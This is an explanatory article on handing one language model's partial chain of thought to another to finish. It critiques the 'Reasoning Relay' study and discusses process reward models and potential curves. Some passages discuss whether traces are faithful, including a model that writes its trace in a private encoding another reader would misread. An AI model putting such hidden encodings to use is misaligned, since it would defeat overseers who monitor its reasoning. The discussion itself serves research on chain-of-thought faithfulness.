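# Can one language model continue another's partly written chain of thought?

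## What it means to continue another model's reasoning

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. It usually solves hard problems better if it first writes out intermediate steps, and many recent models do this by default. These steps are called its chain of thought, or trace. A trace is ordinary text, so an experimenter can give the first half of one model's trace to a different model to finish.

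*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the model that writes the first part of the reasoning the provider and the model that takes over the receiver. The prefix is the text the receiver gets, and the handover is the moment at which it takes over.

### One token at a time

The small pieces are tokens: short words, parts of longer words, digits, punctuation marks. At each step the model processes all the text so far, including the question, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as a function that feeds on its own output. If *S*ₖ is the text after *k* steps and *M* is the model, then

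*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ)

where ⊕ means "append". No other information passes from one step to the next. The model does compute a great many internal numbers, its activations, while it processes the text, and the software normally stores some of them in a cache. But the cache only saves time, because the model would compute the same numbers again from the same text. Levy and colleagues compare the process to solving a problem on a whiteboard when you lose all memory every ten seconds and may add only one word before each loss. Whatever progress you make has to be on the board.

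A model can continue text it did not write because the function it computes takes the text as input and has no variable for the author. Similarly, a person who takes over at a whiteboard can continue from the words already there.

The receiver gets only the provider's text and computes its own activations from it. Software converts the provider's tokens back into characters, which the receiver then splits into its own tokens. These often differ because models from different developers usually have different vocabularies. For example, "consecutive" may be one token for the provider and two for the receiver. Cheng and colleagues measured the length of each prefix in the provider's tokens but cut at the ends of sentences where they could, so the receiver mostly avoids starting in mid-sentence.

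The words in a trace may not be enough for another model to continue the reasoning because, as Levy and colleagues argue, a model writes its trace for its own later use. They imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), each from the ones before it. The program could add 10 to every result before writing it down and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. Its trace would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, but its calculations would still be correct. A second program that used those numbers without subtracting 10 would immediately make mistakes. Levy and colleagues intend this as a warning to human readers, but it applies equally to a receiving model.

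There is some evidence that ordinary traces do not hide a private code in their choice of words. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a model reword parts of a chain of thought, and accuracy hardly changed on almost all of their tasks. If the answers had depended on such a code, the rewording should have destroyed it and lowered accuracy. However, their chains averaged only four sentences, while the traces of current reasoning models can run to thousands of words.

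### A handover on one problem

Take a short algebra problem: three consecutive even numbers add up to 78, and the task is to find the largest.

1. The provider gets the question and writes a full trace: "Let the smallest number be *n*. The numbers are *n*, *n* + 2 and *n* + 4. Their sum is 3*n* + 6. So 3*n* + 6 = 78 and *n* = 24. The largest is 28."
2. The experimenter cuts the trace after the third sentence and throws the rest away.
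3. The receiver gets the question and the three remaining sentences. It sets 3*n* + 6 equal to 78, finds that *n* is 24, adds 4 and answers 28.
4. A script compares the receiver's answer with the correct one and marks it right.

The script checks only the final number, so a receiver that did all the algebra correctly but stopped at 24 would fail. A receiver that ignored the prefix, divided 78 by 3 to get the middle number and added 2 would pass, even though it hadn't continued the reasoning. If the experimenter had kept the whole trace, the receiver could also have passed by copying 28 from the last sentence. This is called answer leakage, where the prefix already contains the correct final answer.

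In step 3 the receiver could write as much further reasoning as it needed, so the test is a free continuation. In a forced answer, the receiver must give its result immediately, without writing any more reasoning. Given the same three sentences, it would have to solve the equation and add 4 before writing the first digit.

Cheng and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same prefixes. To force an answer, they marked the reasoning as finished and added a cue such as "Based on the reasoning so far, the final answer is:". For a free continuation, they left the reasoning open and added the cue only after the receiver had finished its own part. The forced answer measures roughly what the receiver can get out of the prefix as it stands, while the free continuation measures whether the receiver can build on it. A receiver could easily do badly on the first test and well on the second with a prefix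 like ours, which sets up the right equation but does not solve it.

### Where the prefix goes

Chat models receive text in marked blocks, one for the user's message and one for the model's reply. Reasoning models have another block for thinking before the reply. The experimenter has to put the prefix in one of these blocks.

One way to give a model another model's partial reasoning is to quote it in the user's message after the question, as Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did in *Reasoning Relay*. The other is prefilling, which places the reasoning at the start of the receiver's own thinking, as if the receiver had written it. Li and Goyal (2025) used prefilling in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* to test whether models could use the opening of a stronger model's reasoning.

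The same words can have quite different effects in the two places. The clearest evidence comes from Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, who gave models identical errors either in the user's message or in their own reply. In the simplest case the question was what 1 + 1 makes and the error was "The answer is 3." Tsui defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

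so that 0 means no difference and 1 means that the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. These models often corrected the user and then let the same mistake stand in what looked like their own writing.

Reasoning models mostly lack this weakness. On school mathematics problems with an inserted error, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had a blind spot of 69%. A version that DeepSeek had trained on long reasoning traces scored slightly better with the error in its own reply (91.6%) than in the user's message (88.9%). Tsui attributes the difference to training data, since reasoning traces are full of "Wait" and "But" followed by a correction, and ordinary training examples contain almost none. If the result carries over to handovers, a faulty prefix should harm an ordinary chat model more when it is prefilled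 than when it is quoted, and the placement should matter much less for a reasoning model.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, noticed a related effect in a small case study. They gave models a hint to leave Lincoln out of a list. The models treated the hint as the user's wish when it appeared in the user's message, but as their own decision when it appeared in their thinking.

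Even when prefilled, another model's text is not equivalent to the receiver's own. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the next token. Lower entropy means higher confidence. Each of five chat models was more confident when processing its own answers than another model's answers to the same prompts, even when both were in the reply block. G. and Lindsey also tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with the text in other places and found that authorship and placement each had an effect. The gap in confidence between a model's own text and another's was near zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. A large receiver is therefore probably a little less confident on inherited text than on its own. Lower confidence does not necessarily mean worse answers, and G. and Lindsey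 did not test whether the answers were worse.

Most closed commercial models do not let outsiders prefill their replies, as Tsui notes, so experiments on continuing another model's reasoning rely largely on models whose weights anyone can download.

### Four comparisons

Suppose that a receiver gets 60% of problems right after a handover. Is that reliable? It depends on the comparison. Here is an invented example with 100 problems, each trace cut at the halfway point:

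| Run | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone (receiver baseline) | 45 |
| Provider alone | 80 |
| Handover from provider to receiver | 60 |
| Provider resumes its own cut trace (same-model control) | 78 |

The handover succeeds against the receiver baseline, since the prefix adds 15 correct answers, but fails against the provider's own score, since changing models halfway loses 20. The gain matters to someone who can only afford to run the receiver and has some old traces from a better model. Someone who already runs the provider and hopes to save money by letting a cheaper model finish will care about the loss.

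The same-model control separates the loss caused by cutting and restarting a trace from the loss caused by changing models. Restarting can lower accuracy even with the same model, for instance if the cut falls in the middle of a calculation or the new prompt confuses the model. In the example, the provider still solves 78 problems when it continues its own traces, and a drop of 2 in 100 could easily be chance. Nearly all the loss therefore comes from the change of model. If the control had scored 62, most of the loss would have come from the cut rather than the receiver.

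The receiver's baseline, its score when working alone, has to come from the same problems as the handover, because one model's baseline can vary widely between problem sets. Cheng and colleagues found that SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, alone solved 63% of multiple-choice knowledge questions but only 10% of logic puzzles. A score of 60% after a handover would be a slight loss on the knowledge questions but a 50-point gain on the puzzles.

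Real results split in the same way as the invented ones. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models between linked tasks, such as a series of purchases in which later choices depend on earlier ones, and passed on the whole history, including the reasoning. On the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B alone scored nearly 50 points above the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B alone. When the small model took over with the large model's history, it scored about 35 points above its own baseline, still roughly 15 below the large model. Strong models that inherited a weak model's history generally did worse than when they handled every task themselves.

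The last comparison is between repeated samples. Software picks tokens partly at random, so the same receiver can solve a problem from a given prefix on one run and fail on the next. A score of 60% might mean that the receiver always solves 60% of the problems and never the rest, or that it solves every problem 60% of the time. In the second case, no single answer deserves much trust. Only repeated runs from each prefix can distinguish these cases. They also give an estimate of the prefix's potential, the probability that a model reaches the correct answer from it.

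Li and Goyal drew eight completions per question. Cheng and colleagues drew five per prefix and took a majority vote, which is sensible but makes an inconsistent receiver look more reliable than it is. If each run has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of five is right about 68% of the time.

### An older test with one model

Cutting a chain of thought short began as a way to test whether a model's answer depended on the steps it had written or was settled beforehand. Lanham and colleagues took chains from a model with 175 billion parameters, cut them off after each sentence, and gave each shortened chain back to the same model, which had to answer without reasoning further. If its answer matched the one from the full chain, the missing sentences had probably made no difference. In a companion test, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and had the model continue reasoning from there.

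The chain changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models. In about half of its multiple-choice examples, the model gave the same answer whenever it was forced to answer, from before the first step of reasoning through the last.

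If a model would give the same answer with no chain at all, we learn almost nothing about the prefix from a correct answer after a handover. Algebra is therefore a better subject for handover experiments than school science, because the answers depend more on the written steps. Lanham and colleagues always gave the chain back to the model that had written it. Lu and colleagues later tested handovers between different models, using pairs of Gemma and Llama models on competition-style mathematics.

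## The direct experiment on mathematics problems

Lu and colleagues took the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a set of high-school and college-level questions, and had one model, the provider, write a full solution to each. They then cut every solution at three points and gave the beginnings to another model, the receiver, to finish. The providers were Gemma-3-4B, a Google DeepMind model with 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion. The receivers were a smaller model from each family, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. All four are ordinary chat models, not reasoning models.

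Each receiver continued solutions from each provider, giving two pairs within a family and two across families. With three cuts per solution, there were twelve conditions and 60,000 continued solutions, one for each prefix and receiver. The receivers continued freely in every test. A script checked the final answers, and a separate model scored each step.

### Cutting by log-probability

Lu and colleagues chose the cuts by the provider's confidence instead of by length. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. It is 0 for a token that the model considers certain, and falls further below zero the less likely the token is. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives −0.69 and 0.01 gives −4.6.

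The cumulative log-probability is the running total. If ℓⱼ is the log-probability of token *j*, the total after *i* tokens is

*L*ᵢ = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓᵢ

and the total for a whole solution of *n* tokens is *L*ₙ. The 25% cut is supposed to fall where the running total reaches a quarter of *L*ₙ, and the 50% and 75% cuts work the same way.

Suppose a solution has eight tokens. The provider gives tokens 2, 6, 7 and 8 a probability of one half each and is certain of the rest. The four uncertain tokens contribute equally to the total, so the 25% cut comes after token 2, the 50% cut after token 6 and the 75% cut after token 7. Real solutions are similarly uneven. Copying an equation from the line above adds almost nothing to the total, because the model is nearly certain of every token, while choosing between "So" and "Therefore" can add quite a lot. A 25% prefix may therefore contain much more or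 much less than a quarter of the text or of the mathematics.

The paper's formula mistakenly places the 25% cut at the first token for which *L*ᵢ ≥ 0.25 *L*ₙ. The running total *L*ᵢ starts near zero and falls to a negative *L*ₙ, so the condition is already true at the first token unless that token alone accounts for more than a quarter of the total. In the eight-token example, *L*₁ is 0, so all three cuts would come after token 1.

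Lu and colleagues almost certainly didn't run the rule as printed. If they had, the three prefixes would have been nearly identical, and one receiver's accuracy would not have risen by 20 points between the 25% and 75% cuts. They probably compared the numbers without their minus signs, which gives the intended rule.

Even the intended rule ignores sentence boundaries. The running total usually crosses a threshold at a token where the provider's uncertainty was high, and that token can easily be in the middle of a sentence or an equation.

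### Accuracy before and after the handover

These are the four solo accuracies and the twelve accuracies after a handover, all in percent:

| Provider | Provider alone | Receiver | Receiver alone | 25% cut | 50% cut | 75% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4B | 68.06 | Gemma-1B | 36.28 | 41.76 | 49.86 | 55.26 |
| Gemma-4B | 68.06 | Llama-8B | 47.76 | 43.60 | 53.24 | 63.80 |
| Llama-70B | 60.80 | Gemma-1B | 36.28 | 36.16 | 38.50 | 41.98 |
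| Llama-70B | 60.80 | Llama-8B | 47.76 | 42.18 | 46.26 | 50.06 |

All twelve handovers scored below the provider, by between 4 and 26 points. The abstract of *Reasoning Relay* describes hybrid chains as often preserving final accuracy and sometimes improving it. That cannot be true relative to the provider. Relative to the receiver, it is true in eight of the twelve conditions. Here are the differences from the receiver baseline, in percentage points:

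| Provider → receiver | 25% cut | 50% cut | 75% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4B → Gemma-1B | +5.48 | +13.58 | +18.98 |
| Gemma-4B → Llama-8B | −4.16 | +5.48 | +16.04 |
| Llama-70B → Gemma-1B | −0.12 | +2.22 | +5.70 |
| Llama-70B → Llama-8B | −5.58 | −1.50 | +2.30 |

With 5,000 problems, the standard error of a difference between two of these accuracies is about 1 point, so differences under 2 points could be chance. The two large losses at the 25% cut are much larger than that. Llama-8B solved fewer problems when given the opening of a stronger model's solution than when it started from scratch.

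Llama-8B may have done worse because some prefixes were heading towards a wrong answer. Llama-70B's own answer was wrong on 39% of the problems and Gemma-4B's on 32%, and Llama-8B alone would have solved some of these. A correct prefix could also start Llama-8B on a method it cannot carry out. Or the handover itself may be the problem, since a fragment that stops mid-sentence could disrupt any model's reasoning. Llama-8B lost a similar amount with both providers at the 25% cut, which fits this last explanation fairly well, but Gemma-1B received the same fragments and lost nothing.

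Results split by whether the provider had solved the problem would help decide between these explanations, but Lu and colleagues report only the totals. They also didn't check for answer leakage, which may account for some of the large gains at the 75% cut.

Lu and colleagues hope that strong models can handle the most uncertain parts of a problem and leave the rest to lighter ones. The best handover in the table is a poor example of this. Llama-8B reached 63.80% from Gemma-4B's longest prefixes, but it has twice as many parameters as Gemma-4B, and Gemma-4B would have scored 68.06% by finishing its own solutions.

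### Does it help to stay within a family?

Llama-8B was the more accurate receiver at every cut, whether or not it came from the same family as the model that wrote the prefix. After Gemma-4B's prefixes, it was more accurate than the receiver from Gemma's own family by 1.84, 3.38 and 8.54 points. After Llama-70B's prefixes, it was more accurate than the receiver from the other family by 6 to 8 points. These results do not support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that belonging to the same family plays "a decisive role" in whether a handover works.

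One could reply that Llama-8B is simply the better model and that we should look at each receiver's change from its own baseline. But then Gemma-1B comes out ahead both times:

| Measure | Better receiver of Gemma-4B's prefixes | Better receiver of Llama-70B's prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the handover | Llama-8B (other family) | Llama-8B (same family) |
| Gain over the receiver baseline | Gemma-1B (same family) | Gemma-1B (other family) |

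Llama-8B is more accurate to begin with and Gemma-1B has more room to improve, which explains the results more simply than an effect of family does. Family appears to help Llama's prefixes and hurt Gemma's when measured by accuracy, but to do the opposite when measured by gains.

Lu and colleagues may have missed this because they treated the receivers as equally strong. They cite published MATH scores of 48.0% for Gemma-1B and 47.2% for Llama-8B and describe the two as performing comparably. In their own runs, though, Gemma-1B scored only 36.28%, more than 11 points below Llama-8B. One of their main examples is Gemma-1B's score of 36.16% when continuing from Llama-70B's early prefixes. They describe this as a relative decline of nearly 40% from Llama-70B's 60.80%, and as a sign that the two families reason in incompatible ways. But Gemma-1B scored almost the same with no prefix, so the early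 prefixes made little difference to its score.

Both receivers did better with Gemma-4B's prefixes than with Llama-70B's. The differences at the three cuts were 5.60, 11.36 and 13.28 points for Gemma-1B, and 1.42, 6.98 and 13.74 points for Llama-8B, even though Llama-70B is a larger model from Llama-8B's own family. Gemma-4B was the more accurate provider in these tests, despite being far smaller than Llama-70B.

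The fairest test of family uses all four pairs together. The two same-family pairs contain each provider once and each receiver once, and so do the two cross-family pairs. If we average each kind, the differences in solo strength cancel out, at least roughly:

| Average accuracy (%) | 25% cut | 50% cut | 75% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 41.97 | 48.06 | 52.66 |
| Different family | 39.88 | 45.87 | 52.89 |
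| Difference (points) | +2.09 | +2.19 | −0.23 |

Staying within a family gives a 2-point advantage at the first two cuts and none at the last. The standard error of these differences is about 0.7 points, so the advantage is probably not chance, but it is much smaller than the effect of changing the provider or moving the cut. Because each family has only one provider, the advantage could also reflect some peculiarity of these particular models. Only tests with several providers from each family could rule that out.

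### Two measures of gain and loss

Lu and colleagues rely partly on two calculated columns for their conclusion about families. They define the normalized relative gain of a provider A as

(*A*′ − *A*) / *A*

where *A* is the provider's accuracy alone and *A*′ is the accuracy when another model finishes its prefixes. Since every handover scored below its provider, all twelve values should be negative. Six of the published values are positive.

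For Gemma-4B and Gemma-1B at the 25% cut, the formula gives (41.76 − 68.06) / 68.06 = −0.386, but the published value is +0.3678. Using the receiver's accuracy as the starting point gives +0.151, which also does not match. Neither calculation reproduces any of the twelve published values from the accuracies.

This matters because Lu and colleagues use the column as evidence. From the same early prefixes, Gemma-1B has a gain of 0.3678 and Llama-8B only 0.3196, and they infer that Llama-8B made less use of Gemma's reasoning. But in the same column, Llama-8B's gain falls from 0.3196 to 0.1853 as the prefixes get longer, while its accuracy rises from 43.60% to 63.80%. Elsewhere they describe a drop from 0.3678 to 0.3500 as a rise.

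The second measure, cross-model degradation, is in better shape. All twelve values equal the share of the provider's accuracy that the handover lost:

(provider alone − handover) / provider alone

For the pair above, degradation is (68.06 − 41.76) / 68.06 = 0.386, which matches the published value. The symbols in the printed formula are muddled and, read strictly, would compare the handover with the receiver's own accuracy, but the published numbers clearly use the provider's accuracy. Calculated this way, degradation is the relative gain with its sign reversed, so the two columns should have carried the same information. The degradation figures also count against the family conclusion for Gemma-4B's prefixes, since Llama-8B lost a smaller share of Gemma-4B's accuracy than Gemma-1B did at every cut.

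### Scoring the steps

A correct final answer does not guarantee correct reasoning. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), mathematicians checked 500 MATH solutions with correct final answers and found a faulty step in 18.8% of them. Lu and colleagues therefore also used a process reward model, which grades each step of a solution.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, describe how to build a process reward model. They paid people to label the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They then trained the model to predict, after each step, the probability that the step is correct. They scored a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities, which estimates the chance that every step is correct. When they generated many solutions to each problem and kept the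 one with the highest score, the chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems held out from training.

Lu and colleagues averaged the step scores instead of multiplying them, so a single fatal error lowers a solution's score much less. A ten-step solution with nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.05 has an average of about 0.90 but a product of about 0.05. A solution with ten steps at 0.85 has a lower average, 0.85, but a higher product, about 0.20. Averaging therefore ranks the first solution higher, even though it almost certainly contains a mistake.

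The choice of rule can also make a difference on real solutions. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared the product with the geometric mean, which corrects for the number of steps, using the same step scores from a Qwen reward model. The two rules picked different solutions on 216 of 500 MATH problems, but the number of correct answers hardly changed (372 with the product, 369 with the geometric mean). Zheng did not test the plain average.

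These are the average step scores that Lu and colleagues report:

| Provider | Provider alone | Receiver | Receiver alone | 25% cut | 50% cut | 75% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4B | 0.8952 | Gemma-1B | 0.7904 | 0.7966 | 0.8002 | 0.8032 |
| Gemma-4B | 0.8952 | Llama-8B | 0.8522 | 0.8393 | 0.8585 | 0.8697 |
| Llama-70B | 0.8725 | Gemma-1B | 0.7904 | 0.7566 | 0.7730 | 0.7811 |
| Llama-70B | 0.8725 | Llama-8B | 0.8522 | 0.8323 | 0.8456 | 0.8543 |

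None of the twelve handovers matched the provider's score, but six beat the receiver's own. The same averaging across pairs again gives handovers within a family a small advantage of 0.017 at the first cut, 0.007 at the second and 0.003 at the third.

The scores follow accuracy only loosely. Gemma-1B's accuracy from Gemma-4B's prefixes rose by 13.5 points between the first and last cuts, but its score rose by less than 0.01. This is odd because the paper describes scoring the full hybrid chain, and a longer prefix should contain more of Gemma-4B's steps, which averaged about 0.90 in complete solutions. Gemma-1B may often have restarted with a whole solution of its own, or the scores may in practice have covered mainly the part Gemma-1B wrote. With Llama-70B's prefixes, Gemma-1B scored below its solo level at every cut, even where its answers were right more often than when it worked alone.

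It is also unclear which reward model produced these numbers. Lu and colleagues call it Qwen2.5-PRM and cite *ProcessBench* as the source. They say it was trained on PRM800K, the labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, and Math-Shepherd, a set of automatic labels. But in *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues trained their model on PRM800K alone. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used both sets in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, but for separate models.

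The difference matters because the two models miss errors at very different rates. On MATH solutions with a known error, the model trained on PRM800K found the first faulty step 48.0% of the time, while the one trained on Math-Shepherd found it only 18.9% of the time. Both accepted at least 90% of the error-free solutions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to how Math-Shepherd labels steps. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the share of correct final answers becomes that step's label. The share estimates how likely the step is to lead to a correct answer, but a capable model can reach the right answer even from a wrong step. A handover experiment that counts only final answers can miss wrong steps for the same reason.

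*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found the same leniency on another benchmark. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model recognized 95.36% of correct steps but only 30.66% of incorrect ones. The paper traces the problem partly to the training data, since 73.1% of the labeled steps in PRM800K are correct. A lenient grader would explain why Gemma-1B averages 0.79 per step but solves only 36% of the problems.

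The training and test problems may also overlap. Lightman and colleagues included 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems in PRM800K. *ProcessBench* removed the problems that appeared in its own benchmark, but this would still leave many of the problems that Lu and colleagues tested. If Lu and colleagues used that model, it had probably trained on graded solutions to much of their test set.

For all these reasons, the step scores are weak evidence that hybrid reasoning is sound.

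### The prompt and the missing control

Lu and colleagues quoted the prefix in the user's message, along with an instruction to solve the problem step by step. In a separate system message, they requested numbered steps and a final answer. The published prompt doesn't identify the text after the question as an unfinished solution or tell the receiver to continue it. A receiver could reasonably treat the fragment as part of the question, or as a hint, and start from the beginning.

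With prefilling, faulty prefixes might have done more damage, given the blind spot that Tsui found in ordinary chat models.

The most serious gap is the lack of a same-model control. If Llama-8B also fell to about 43% when it resumed the first quarter of its own solutions, changing models would not explain the early losses. If it stayed near 48%, the provider's text would be the cause. Lu and colleagues attribute the losses to differences in style and internal representation between families, but without this control they cannot separate those differences from the effect of interruption.

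The paper is also inconsistent about how the receivers chose their tokens. According to the method section, both providers and receivers sampled at temperature 0.7, which favors likely tokens but leaves some randomness. According to the limitations section, however, the continuations were "deterministic", which normally means that the model always takes the most likely token. If the receivers did sample, one completion per prefix gives a decent average over 5,000 problems but doesn't measure how consistent a receiver is on the same prefix. If the continuations were deterministic and the solo runs were not, the comparison with the receiver baseline would mix the effect of the prefix with the effect of the sampling setting.

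### Later versions and related tests

Lu and colleagues presented the work at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on responsible and trustworthy foundation models, and they describe interchangeable reasoning as a way to examine trustworthiness. They posted the paper on 16 December 2025. In January 2026 its submission history listed only the original version, with no correction to the cut rule or the gain column.

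No one seems to have directly replicated *Reasoning Relay*. The closest later experiment, by Cheng and colleagues, used different models, problems and cuts, and their paper does not cite *Reasoning Relay*. They avoided several of the weaknesses above by prefilling the prefix, sampling repeatedly and checking when the correct answer first appeared in the provider's text. But they used each model only as a provider or only as a receiver, so they too had no same-model control. In both experiments the stronger model always went first.

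## How the point of truncation changes the result

For every pair of models Lu and colleagues tested, the receiver did better the later they cut the provider's solution. But they made only three cuts per solution and ran one continuation from each, so they could not tell whether the improvement came gradually or all at once when the provider found the right idea. To tell the difference, an experimenter has to cut a chain in many places and continue it many times from each.

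### Potential

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues at Apple (2026) measured potential, the probability that a model reaches the correct answer from a given prefix. They mostly had models continue their own chains. The potential of the first *t* tokens of a chain is *p*ₜ, so *p*₀, the potential of an empty prefix, is the probability that the model solves the problem from scratch.

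Calculating a potential exactly would require following every possible continuation, so Bachmann and colleagues estimated it by sampling 128 continuations from each prefix and taking the share that ended correctly. The standard error is largest when the true potential is 0.5, where it is about 0.04. They also limited the prefix and continuation together to 32,000 tokens, so a later cut did not allow a longer chain of thought overall.

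Measuring a curve at 20 points along a 10,000-token chain takes nearly 13 million tokens, which may be why most handover experiments sample only a few continuations per prefix.

### Why potential rises on average in correct chains

Bachmann and colleagues used Bayes' rule and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to prove that, among a model's chains that end correctly, the average potential never falls as the prefixes get longer.

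Suppose a model has written *t* tokens. Some choices of the next token would raise its potential and others would lower it. Weighted by the model's own probabilities, these changes cancel out exactly, because the potential already takes every possible next token into account:

E[*p*ₜ₊₁ given the first *t* tokens] = *p*ₜ

where E means the average. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game behaves the same way. Over all of the model's chains, right and wrong, the average potential therefore stays at *p*₀ from beginning to end.

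The correct chains are a biased selection from these. A prefix with a potential of 0.8 goes on to a correct answer four times as often as one with 0.2, so it counts four times as heavily. Each prefix gets the weight *p*ₜ / *p*₀, and the average potential among correct chains is

E[*p*ₜ × *p*ₜ / *p*₀] = E[*p*ₜ²] / *p*₀

The next token spreads the potentials further apart or leaves them where they are, without changing their average. Spreading numbers out around a fixed average raises the average of their squares:

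E[*p*ₜ₊₁²] = E[*p*ₜ²] + E[(*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ)²]

The last term cannot be negative, so the average among correct chains cannot fall.

For example, suppose a model starts a problem with one of two methods, equally often, and succeeds 80% of the time with the first and 20% with the second. The average potential after this choice is 0.5, the same as before the choice. But 80% of the correct chains used the first method, so the average potential among correct chains is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The formula gives the same result: ((0.64 + 0.04) / 2) / 0.5 = 0.68.

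A single correct chain can still lose potential. In this example, one correct chain in five used the worse method, and its potential fell from 0.5 to 0.2 before recovering. The proposition covers only the average, so it is consistent with the erratic curves that Bachmann and colleagues measured, though they describe those curves as going against it.

### When another model reads the chain

The proof works only if the same model chooses the next token and finishes the chain. In a handover, the provider chooses the tokens but the receiver finishes the chain, so the receiver's potential is the one that matters. Changes in that potential need not cancel out. Selecting chains that the provider finished correctly does not help, because the receiver might not have finished them correctly.

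Suppose a problem can be solved by geometry or algebra. Working alone, the receiver uses each method half the time. It succeeds 90% of the time with geometry and 30% with algebra, so it solves the problem 60% of the time overall. The provider always uses algebra and always succeeds. If we cut the provider's chain just after it chooses algebra, the receiver's potential, meaning its chance of solving the problem, drops from 60% to 30%.

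In this example, the provider makes no mistakes and all its chains end correctly. A longer prefix might still help the receiver recover if it contains the hard part of the algebra, so the receiver's curve could fall and then rise. Llama-8B's results in the previous section have this shape, with losses at the 25% cut and gains at the 75% cut, although they could have other causes.

### What the curves look like

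Most of the published curves come from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students whose answers are whole numbers. Bachmann and colleagues drew 128 chains for each of the 30 problems from 2024, kept the ones that ended correctly and left out problems that a model always solved. They then counted how many curves had each of four features:

- **Insight:** the potential rises by more than 40 points from one measured point to the next, not counting the last two steps.
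- **Late spike:** it is still below 5% at the second-to-last point.
- **Tangent:** it falls by at least 30 points, possibly over several steps.
- **Monotone:** it never falls by more than 10 points in one step.

| Model | Insight | Late spike | Tangent | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% | 20% | 5% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 14% | 9.5% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 6% | 33% | 15% |
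| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 5% | 40% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55% | 10% | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 0% | 18% | 36% |

Sudden gains are common in all six models, so for many correct chains the result should depend heavily on whether the handover comes just before or just after a particular step. A cut during a tangent would also give the receiver a worse starting point than an earlier cut, even though the provider later recovered.

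Only the two Qwen3 models are reasoning models. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have less steady curves and more tangents, but the table does not really support this. Qwen3-32B had a steadier curve and fewer tangents than either Llama model. The two Qwen2.5 models had the fewest tangents, so the difference may depend more on the model family.

The last column probably also makes the curves look rougher than they are. If the true potential stayed at 0.5 along the whole chain, 128 samples at each of 20 points would still show a drop of more than 10 percentage points somewhere about two times in three, by chance alone. Insights and tangents require much larger changes, so noise should affect them far less.

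A late spike means that the model would almost always have failed if it had restarted from a point near the end of its own correct chain. Bachmann and colleagues attribute most late spikes to lucky guesses. In one example, Qwen3-0.6B reasoned at length without making progress, then wrote that it was guessing and answered 80, which was correct. The earlier part of such a chain contains nothing useful to a receiver.

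The curves look different on other tasks. On MATH-500, a sample of the problems that Lu and colleagues used, at most 2% of correct chains had a late spike and 19% to 30% had an insight. On short programming tasks, 73% of Qwen2.5-7B's curves were monotone. Hard problems seem to produce more of these sudden changes, perhaps because the models can already do most steps of an easy problem.

### One AIME trace

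In one problem from 2024, Alice chooses a set A of positive integers. Bob then lists every finite set of positive integers whose largest element belongs to A, and his list has 2,024 sets. The task is to find the sum of the elements of A.

If the largest element of a set is *a*, each of the *a* − 1 smaller numbers can be in the set or not. That gives 2^(*a* − 1) sets for each *a* in A, and these powers of two must add up to 2,024. There is only one way to write 2,024 as a sum of different powers of two:

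2,024 = 2¹⁰ + 2⁹ + 2⁸ + 2⁷ + 2⁶ + 2⁵ + 2³

The elements of A are therefore 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 4, and their sum is 55.

Qwen2.5-7B found this solution in the trace that Bachmann and colleagues examined. The model wrote down the equation early, but the trace's potential hardly moved. The potential rose when the trace stated that the binary form of 2,024 determines the exponents, which most people would also consider the key idea. It jumped again at the word "corresponding", where the model began to turn the exponents into elements of A. When Bachmann and colleagues removed this word, the model continued with unnecessary calculations and got the elements wrong. They suggest that the word commits the model to writing down concrete values.

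In another Qwen2.5 trace, the model solved most of a pair of equations with little gain in potential. The large gain came when it substituted the first unknown back into an equation to find the second, a step that is much easier for a person. These are single examples chosen to illustrate the point, but they suggest that human readers may be bad at guessing where to cut. The obstacle may also be specific to one model, and a different receiver might not need the word "corresponding".

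### Weak receivers and strong providers

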